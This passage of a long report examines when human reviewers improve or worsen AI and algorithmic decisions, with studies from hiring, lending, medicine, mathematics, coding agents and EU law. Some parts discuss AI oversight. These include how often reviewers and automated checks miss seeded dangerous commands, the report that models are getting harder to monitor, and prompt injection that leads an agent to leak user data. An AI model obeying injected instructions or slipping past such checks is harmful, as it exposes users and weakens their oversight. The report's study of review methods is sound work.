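Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers went against the test by counting an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of four greens, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 16, which would come from hiring both reds ahead of the other eight applicants, so the exception rate is 4/16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%, which is not an override rate because it is not a share of all recommendations.

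Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired worse workers, whereas they should have hired better ones if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not measure. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above the average (roughly 10 points), new workers stayed about 6% less time, even compared with workers hired at the same location from similar applicants. The firm also gained much less from introducing the test where exceptions were common.

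Hoffman and colleagues did not assign managers or applicants at random, and they could not see who was offered a job. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would therefore seem to have overridden the test. This was less likely when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held when the researchers looked only at those cases.

They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over applicants rated green stayed about 14% longer than those rated red who were hired before them. They stayed only 4% longer than those rated yellow who were hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the quarter of hires with data on output, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so there was no sign that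 they were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

These results are good evidence that many of the exceptions were mistakes, though some managers may have had useful information. The results come from simple jobs that people do alone. An interview could reveal more about a candidate for a job that requires teamwork or complex judgment.

### Overseers and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

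The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. Those in human resources earned more if the applicant they hired had done more sums, and those in banking earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

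Some professionals decided alone, and others received advice from one of two AI models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans, while the "fair" model used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

According to a conference abstract by the same group, participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever model it came from. Tossing a coin to choose between two applicants would produce about 50% agreement with the advice. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

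The professionals overrode the AI often, at a rate of 45%, but this did not stop the discrimination. They favored Germans whether they used the generic model, the fair model or no AI. They favored women without AI, men with the generic model, and neither gender with the fair model. Their stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices just as much with either model as without one.

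The participants had almost no useful private information. The generic model had the same facts they did, and the fair model lacked only gender and nationality, which participants were supposed to ignore. The experiment is therefore a good test of what people add when they know nothing more than the system, but it is weak evidence about a recruiter who has met the applicant. It was also a game with small payments, and nobody's job or loan was at stake.

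In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that attitude may notice that advice is discriminatory and still accept it if it seems to suit the company.

### Skill

The better bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, so skill can affect the quality of overrides without affecting their frequency.

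Being good at a task doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging advice about it. *Beyond AI advice* ranked people by their accuracy without AI in five datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The people who were most accurate unaided were also the most accurate with AI advice, but they were not consistently better at telling right advice from wrong. Their advantage with AI seems to have come mainly from being more accurate to begin with.

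Experience may also make people harder to persuade. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. Those with more experience moved less toward the AI's estimate, as did those who were more confident. This predicts more overrides, but it doesn't show that the experienced pathologists resisted the AI mainly when it was wrong.

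### Pay, stakes and reputation

The way loan officers are paid can stop them from making good overrides, as it did at the American bank that rewarded lending. It can also discourage bad overrides, as it seems to have done at the Chinese lender once defaults counted in officers' evaluations.

Rewards for accuracy can make people more willing to question AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake overrode the AI's advice more often and gave more correct answers. They also admitted ignorance more often, though still rarely. In one experiment, having money at stake raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7% among people with AI advice, compared with 35% among people who had neither advice nor money at stake.

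Concern about reputation can also raise the override rate, but with the opposite effect on accuracy. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 people through Upwork, an online labor market, to label blurred photographs. Workers chose a label, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch if the suggestion differed from their choice. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay.

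The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers chosen at random, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Those workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They were no better at choosing when to switch. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI.

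Almog explains this with a rule. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own, *p*, is below the AI's accuracy, *κ*. If being seen to rely on the AI carries a penalty worth *λ* in accuracy, they will switch only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*. If the AI is 85% accurate and the penalty is worth 10 percentage points, the threshold falls to 75%, so a worker who is 80% sure keeps an answer that is less likely to be right than the AI's.

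Their fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked some of the workers to rate others, the raters marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. An employer that displays override rates to show that its staff think for themselves could therefore encourage bad overrides.

Fear of blame can also make people more likely to follow the advice, as it may have done when Kentucky's law began recommending release. Concern for reputation probably lowers the override rate in workplaces where making a mistake against official advice looks worse than seeming unable to decide without it, and raises the rate where seeming dependent looks worse.

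### Workload and feedback

Heavy workloads and time pressure seem to make people accept more advice, but most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathologists moved about 48% of the way toward the AI's estimate when they had enough time and 54% when they were rushed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), which seems to report the same experiment, found no significant effect of time pressure on accuracy.

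That earlier paper also examined whether the pathologists' estimates fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. The AI's advice led a pathologist to cross the threshold in 67 of 560 estimates, and 38 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average, so people can benefit from advice overall even if they often follow it when they shouldn't.

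*Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on customer service in which participants relied on an algorithm more when customers arrived faster. The effect grew over time, because busy participants had more chances to see how well the algorithm did. A later version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance*, reports that participants with a good algorithm gave better recommendations than those with none, while those with a poor one did slightly worse. Extra deference under pressure can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the system is better than a rushed person.

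Feedback should help people learn which of their overrides are right, but there is little field evidence that it does. Penda's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching that included their own rates, but the software also became faster at about the same time. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

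Reviewers can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose a hiring manager chooses ten applicants who scored yellow on a hiring test over ten who scored green, and six of those hired are still there after six months. The manager remembers six successes and concludes that the test is too strict. If seven of the ten green applicants would have stayed, the exceptions were a mistake on average, but the manager has no way to observe that. Useful feedback has to include an estimate of what would have happened if the reviewer had followed the advice.

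### Who should judge first

In the German mammography program, radiologists read the most suspicious scans before seeing any objection from the AI, but nobody compared this with the reverse order. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors, who each worked through up to six written cases. The researchers had instructed a customized version of GPT-4 to analyze each case and compare its conclusions with the doctor's.

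Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered on their own first, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise after seeing its response. This second group's first answers scored 75% on average, and their revised answers scored 82%. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%.

The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for patients, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. But the AI alone scored 87% overall, so the doctors didn't improve on it in either order.

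Revising after seeing the AI raised the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Having the doctor answer first also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers, but they seem to have influenced it anyway. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the AI analyze the case before showing it the doctor's answer.

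The trial doesn't show that seeing AI advice first makes people better at rejecting bad advice. The AI was more accurate than unaided doctors, so deferring to it more would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong, in which an independent first judgment should be most useful.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reviews studies of "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. It reports that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

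The type of exercise also affects how many errors people miss. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several exercises meant to make people think critically about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People missed the fewest errors with the exercise called "Assumptions" and the most with "WhatIf".

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who had already formed a strong opinion of a long text seem to have rejected correct suggestions about it, which is the drawback of committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestions. When the task was to spot deceptive behavior, however, people often caught malicious intentions that the AI had missed. Committing first is most useful when the AI often makes mistakes that people can recognize.

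### Asking a second person

*Beyond AI advice* tests a way to keep the independent first judgment without relying on people to change their minds. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this arrangement with ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and predicting rearrest. They paired people's unaided answers in every possible combination and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of about 4.5.

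The first person and the AI disagreed in about 340 of every 1,000 cases, and these disagreements explain the result. The AI was right in roughly 210 of them and wrong in 130. When the AI was right, people who received advice adopted its answer 34% of the time, while tiebreakers agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received advice rejected its answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected it 47% of the time. The table converts these rates into numbers of cases.

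| Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Person with AI advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 210) | 71 | 149 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected (of 130) | 104 | 61 |
| Right final decisions (of 340) | 175 | 210 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 43% | 50% |

People who have already answered tend to keep their answer, which helps when they are right and hurts when they are wrong. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend and works out the case from scratch. If the AI is right, a competent person will often reach the same answer. But the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so the tiebreaker often makes the same mistake.

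The arrangement therefore catches fewer of the AI's errors than ordinary advice does. It is still more accurate overall because it rejects far fewer right answers, which are more common than errors. By the table's figures, it accepts 78 more right answers and misses 43 more errors, so ordinary advice would be better if catching an error were worth more than about 1.8 times as much as keeping a right answer. That break-even ratio is closer to three in the study's estimates for all cases, including those with no disagreement. In cancer screening, the relative value of catching an error could easily be higher than that.

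Always accepting the AI's answer in these disagreements would also have produced 210 right decisions. On average, the tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate than giving people advice but about as accurate as the AI alone, though results varied between tasks.

The result also depends on the tiebreaker's skill. With a poor performer breaking the ties, people did slightly worse than with AI advice. With a strong one, the gain ranged from about 6 points for people already good at the task to 17 for weak performers. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and save its experts for disagreements. But between 22% and 49% of cases would need a second person. A real tiebreaker would also know that the case was disputed, which nobody in these data did.

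### How strong the evidence is

The table compares the causes across fields. "Field" means that the evidence comes from people doing real work.

| Cause | Effect on override rate | Effect on override quality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Varies | Better if it is relevant to the outcome | Costello and colleagues; Grimon and Mills (field) |
| Reviewer's own biases or mistaken beliefs | Higher | Worse | Hoffman and colleagues (field); Gaudeul and colleagues (experiment) |
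| Individual skill | Little difference between better and worse judges | Much better among a minority | Angelova and colleagues (field) |
| Bonus for lending more | Lower, as officers relied more on credit scores | Worse, as officers ignored bad signs | Agarwal and Ben-David (field) |
| Visible reliance on AI | Higher | Worse | Almog (field) |
| Workload | Lower | Unclear | *Stuck on Suggestions*; Snyder and colleagues (experiments) |
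| Feedback and coaching | Lower | Probably better | Korom and colleagues (field) |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Usually higher | Catches more errors but can spoil more right answers | *AI Watchdog*; *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (experiments) |
| Independent tiebreaker | Lower | Better on average, but catches fewer errors | *Beyond AI advice* (simulation) |

The evidence on incentives is among the strongest, because the bank changed the pay of only some officers and Almog randomly assigned workers in a real but simple job. The evidence on private information is also good, because the trials with suppliers and social workers were randomized and measured late payments and injuries as well as agreement with the system. But neither trial varied what people knew, so the role of private information is partly an inference.

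Differences in skill are well established for bail judges in one city, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy has reliably predicted who overrides well. The evidence on feedback is the weakest, because the only field result comes from a program that changed several things at once.

Nobody has yet tested the order of judgment or the independent tiebreaker on live cases. Either could work differently when the reviewer is busy, knows the colleague whose answer is in dispute, or will take the blame for a mistake.

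These causes can also interact. For example, the Chinese loan officers' private information became more valuable after their evaluations changed.

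## Reviewing output beyond the reviewer's expertise

Most of the reviewers described so far could have worked out the right answer themselves, at least in the cases where their overrides helped. Many AI models now outperform their reviewers, and some produce work that the reviewer could not have produced. Review can still improve these models' results, but this gets harder as the models improve, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

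### A better system and the same reviewer

Reviewer A in the earlier example caught 60% of wrong outputs (*c* = 0.60) and wrongly changed 1% of right ones (*f* = 0.01). The table shows what happens when this reviewer checks 10,000 outputs from systems of different accuracy.

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review | Review helps if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
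| 95% | 300 | 95 | 97.05% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 60 | 99 | 98.61% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 6 | 100 | 98.96% | 0.06% |

As a system becomes more accurate, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and slightly more right answers to change by mistake. Review stops helping once the system's accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 98.4% for Reviewer A.

It is also hard to confirm that a reviewer's *f* is low enough. To be 95% confident that *f* is below 0.6%, an institution would have to watch the reviewer handle about 500 correct outputs without wrongly changing any. A threshold of 0.06% would require about 5,000.

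The catch rate may fall too, because a better system probably makes fewer of the obvious mistakes. Suppose the 95% accurate system makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs. The reviewer catches all 300 obvious ones and none of the 200 subtle ones, so *c* is 60%. A newer system makes 100 errors, of which 20 are obvious. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but *c* is now 20%, and review lowers accuracy from 99% to 98.2%. This may be why people were worse at detecting false face matches at the strictest system setting, as mentioned earlier.

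This arithmetic gives all errors equal weight. With the 99% accurate system and the original catch rate of 60%, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and spoils 99 right outputs. The review is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 1.65 times as much harm as a spoiled right output. With the 99.9% accurate system, a missed error has to do about 17 times as much harm.

It also assumes that the reviewer checks everything. Suppose that 90 of the newer system's 100 errors fall among 1,000 unusual cases, and Reviewer A checks only those. With the original *c* and *f*, the reviewer corrects 54 errors and makes 9 correct outputs wrong, raising overall accuracy from 99% to about 99.4%. Selective review can therefore raise accuracy where full review lowers it, but only if someone can identify the error-prone cases in advance.

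### Shared information and double counting

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system may still have information the system lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when that information is enough for a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone.

In the model, a person and an AI both try to estimate the truth, which is a number, from many small clues that each have some error. Each has some of the clues and averages them. An estimate based on more clues has higher *precision*, the inverse of the variance of its error. The *overlap*, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

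Overlap matters because people tend to treat two sources as independent when they are not, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease. An X-ray then quadruples the odds from 1 to 4 to even, which raises the chance to 50%. An AI given only the same X-ray also reports signs of the disease. If the doctor counts this as fresh evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 80%, even though the AI had no new evidence.

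Independent evidence is worth that much, and sometimes more. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a person and flags the disease, the chance that the person has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

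Let *b* be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's clues and *m* that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are then

person alone = 1/(*b* + *h*)

AI alone = 1/(*b* + *m*)

person with AI = 1/*T* + 2*λm*/*T*², where *T* = *b* + *h* + *m*

The last formula is for a person who double counts. The term 1/*T* is the error they would have if all the AI's clues were new to them, and 2*λm*/*T*² is the extra error from overlap. The table applies the formulas with *b* and *h* both set to 1 and an overlap of 0.67. Its last column shows the error for a person who allows for the overlap perfectly. Lower numbers are better.

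| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, combining perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

A weak AI's advice makes this person's decisions slightly worse. When the AI is about as good as the person, the two do best together. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.1, the person should leave the decision to it. A person who combined the information perfectly would always improve on the AI alone, but only very slightly at a precision of 1.4, because the AI already has about 94% of the person's clues.

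The pattern changes with the overlap. If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, advice from even a weak AI helps. With the values of *b* and *h* used here, the pair is never the best choice when the overlap is above 0.75. It is then best for the person to decide alone until the AI is more precise than they are, and for the AI to decide alone after that.

Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually works best if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. That is too strong even within their model, where the AI works best alone only if it is more precise than the person. The AI draws on a fixed pool of clues. If the whole pool contains less information than the person has, as it might when a doctor can examine a patient and the AI sees only a short note, the AI never becomes that precise.

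The model also assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is and make only one kind of mistake. People who stick to their first answer or give in too easily would have different thresholds. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap in a real workplace, and estimating it from the data each side sees could mislead. In the German screening study, the radiologists and the AI looked at the same mammograms but missed different cancers, so they evidently did not use all the same clues.

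Even so, the model helps explain why a credit or child-welfare score can be useful to people who know things the score omits. It also suggests that developers should train AI to predict what people miss rather than repeat what they already know. Giving an AI more of the case file could make it more accurate but leave its reviewer with less to add.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Diagnosis is one of the few tasks on which researchers have compared AI alone with professionals who use it. In the trial of 70 American doctors described earlier, those who used a customized GPT-4 did no better than the model did alone.

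*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two randomized trials of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues. In the diagnostic trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 scored well on its own. In the trial of patient-care decisions, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores but took more of their time, and the doctors who used it did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

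GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models outperform unaided doctors by a wider margin. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with doctors on about 150 primary care cases. The table shows scores out of 100 for Doctorina, a specialized clinical system, and for general models from four developers.

| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
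|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

These scores don't measure how well the physicians would have reviewed the models' answers. Someone who would not have thought of a test may still recognize that it is a good idea, or dangerous for this patient. But a physician who overrode Opus whenever the two disagreed would probably make its plans worse.

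*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examines how doctors handle disagreement with a language model. Forty-six physicians answered questions first alone and then with the model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the correct answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

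So the physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 35% of the cases where they were initially right and the model was wrong. Their catch rate *c* over all the model's errors was probably below 65%, because it also includes questions that both had answered wrongly, where the physician had no right answer to keep. Their accuracy still improved overall because the model corrected many more of their errors than it introduced.

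Comparisons based on written cases probably understate what a doctor can add to an AI, because both get the same facts. The overlap in the Bayesian model is therefore likely to be high. In a clinic, the doctor also decides what to ask, examines the patient and notices when the notes are wrong. But seeing the patient doesn't guarantee good overrides. The clinical officers in Nairobi saw their patients, and the advice they rejected was still mostly sound.

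### Checking a proof without being able to find it

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A person who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a finished one follows the rules. Software can now check mathematical proofs that no person could read in full.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic used AI to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes how its author checked that the code compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

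The reviewer's job is then to make sure the computer has checked the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two other such cubes, and the same is true of all higher powers. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept those two lines as a statement, but it would reject any attempted proof.

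A subtler mismatch can occur when Lean code proves a true theorem that is not the paper's main one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 results with such code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The code was correct in such cases, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could have wrongly concluded that the code verified its main theorem. OpenAI has also retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

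Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less expertise than finding or following the proof, but not always. For example, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI models write the proofs.

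### The lattice results

In November 2026, reviewers had to judge new mathematical results on lattice cryptography that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude had found. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses one of the standards built on it. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's four papers describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

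Lean verified the proofs of the formal statements, and Anthropic used AI models to compare those statements with the papers. But proving that an attack exists does not settle whether a bank should change its software. On November 16, Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its view two weeks later in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

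The panel concluded that the attack does not threaten the current standards. Its advantage appears as *n*, one of the system's parameters, grows, but the standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. Breaking even their weakest versions with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much more than the best earlier attacks need. The panel advised organizations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers and to choose the highest security level they can support.

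Because the work divided into parts, the cryptographers could review a result they had not found themselves. Lean checked the reasoning, and the panel knew how the standards work and how much computation earlier attacks needed. The panel used AI models to help estimate the computation this attack would need, but its conclusion had a huge margin for error. Even if the estimate were a trillion times too high, a factor of about 2⁴⁰, the attack would still be hopelessly impractical.

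Anthropic also reported finding no better way for ordinary computers to attack the main lattice systems, a claim that was harder to check. Lean can verify an attack that someone has found, but not that a search was thorough. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. A reviewer has the same difficulty checking an AI model's report that it found no bugs in a program or no tumor in a scan.

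### When the truth comes late or never

No tool can check a bail recommendation the way Lean checks a proof, and the court never learns how the people it detained would have behaved if released. Diagnoses are easier to check because a biopsy or blood test can sometimes settle a dispute, though a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

It is also hard to judge a single decision by its outcome. If a model estimates a 10% risk of misconduct and the defendant misses a court date, the estimate may still have been right. An institution can test the model on thousands of past cases, but the reviewer has to decide one case before its outcome is known.

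Reviewers who lack the model's expertise may still find parts of its answer easy to check. A nurse who could not have chosen a drug can look up whether the patient is allergic to it, and a clerk can confirm that a conviction listed in a model's output appears in the court record. Such checks can catch a large share of the errors they cover, but they don't cover wrong conclusions drawn from correct facts.

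A reviewer might instead try to follow the model's written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents are AI models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. They provide some of the best data on how people review current AI, because they can require the user's approval before each action and record the decision. The figures below come from Anthropic and are about its own agent, Claude Code, so they may not apply to other products.

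Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

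Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). But an agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, which would give the user more to interrupt. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

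Among actions taken through Anthropic's developer interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step is impractical when there are thousands, or because users who set complex tasks are more experienced. In either case, reviewers tend to see a smaller share of the work when it is hardest to judge.

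Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts presumably concerned harmless commands, so the 3% rejection rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. The higher rate for plans makes sense if users know things about what they want built that the agent doesn't. They can use that knowledge to judge a plan even if the agent is the better programmer.

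To measure how carefully people read permission prompts, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it planted a clearly dangerous command in one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had the expertise to judge these commands, so they failed through inattention. They were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the setting was the same throughout each session, so it does not easily explain why their performance declined. The decline is also better evidence of fatigue than most hospital data on medication warnings, because the researchers knew that every seeded command was dangerous.

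### Using AI to review AI

Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). Readers can calculate from the published counts how much the human reviewers would have added.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. This supports the concern that *c* falls as the system improves, because the errors that the automated check missed were also harder for people to notice.

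The 89% figure is the share of dangerous commands that the check blocks, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocks a safe command. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous and the check wrongly blocked 1% of the safe ones, then out of 10,000 commands it would stop about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and block about 100 safe ones. That may be a good trade, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task, whereas a deleted database may be gone for good. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

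Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with seeded commands, because users chose the mode themselves and an AI model graded the harm.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, though it recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the check misses 11% of dangerous commands.

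An automated check can compensate for a reviewer's inattention, but a lack of expertise is a different problem. One proposal is to have a second AI model criticize the first one's answer, or have two models argue opposite sides, so that the reviewer only has to judge the arguments. This would help if errors are easier to recognize once pointed out. But a reviewer who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the criticism either, and could reject a right answer because of a persuasive objection. In one of the lending experiments described earlier, seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' decisions worse when they had little information about the applicant. The critic may also miss the same errors as the first model, especially if the two were trained on similar data, and their agreement would then not be independent confirmation of the answer.

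### How far the older evidence applies

Bail scores, credit models and medication rules are much simpler than current AI models, so some findings about them carry over better than others.

The arithmetic of review applies to any system whose answers are either right or wrong. It fits less well when a language model writes a ten-page report, which can be mostly right, or right for the wrong reasons. A reviewer may improve one paragraph and make another worse, and an override rate for the whole report would not show either change.

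People pay less attention after many needless prompts, and this probably carries over well to more capable AI, because the coding test found a similar decline with a current AI product. Private information seems to have helped the better judges and the suppliers with a credit slider, but it is less certain to help people reviewing a newer model. The model might read some of that information, though it would still lack whatever nobody had written down.

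The poor results of most bail judges are also uncertain evidence about people who review frontier AI. The judges did worse than a checklist that was only moderately accurate, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers will do better against a stronger system. But a checklist only gives a score, while a language model can also explain its recommendation and answer questions about it, which might expose its mistakes or make them more convincing. The bail data can't show which effect would be larger.

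Attackers can also deliberately cause AI agents to make errors. An agent that reads a web page may find hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger, an attack known as *prompt injection*. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, such attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with an automated reviewer, and in none against three Claude models with Anthropic's own check. Attackers can choose actions that look routine, so a reviewer who is good at catching accidental errors may still miss them. A faulty altimeter or an outdated allergy record can also mislead a pilot or a doctor, but those errors aren't designed to escape notice.

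## Laws that require human review

European laws provide for some human involvement in automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions made without human involvement. Britain now allows more of these decisions but gives the people affected a right to human intervention. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

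### Article 14 of the AI Act

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the full text of the AI Act's oversight rule. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that the people who oversee them can do five things. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

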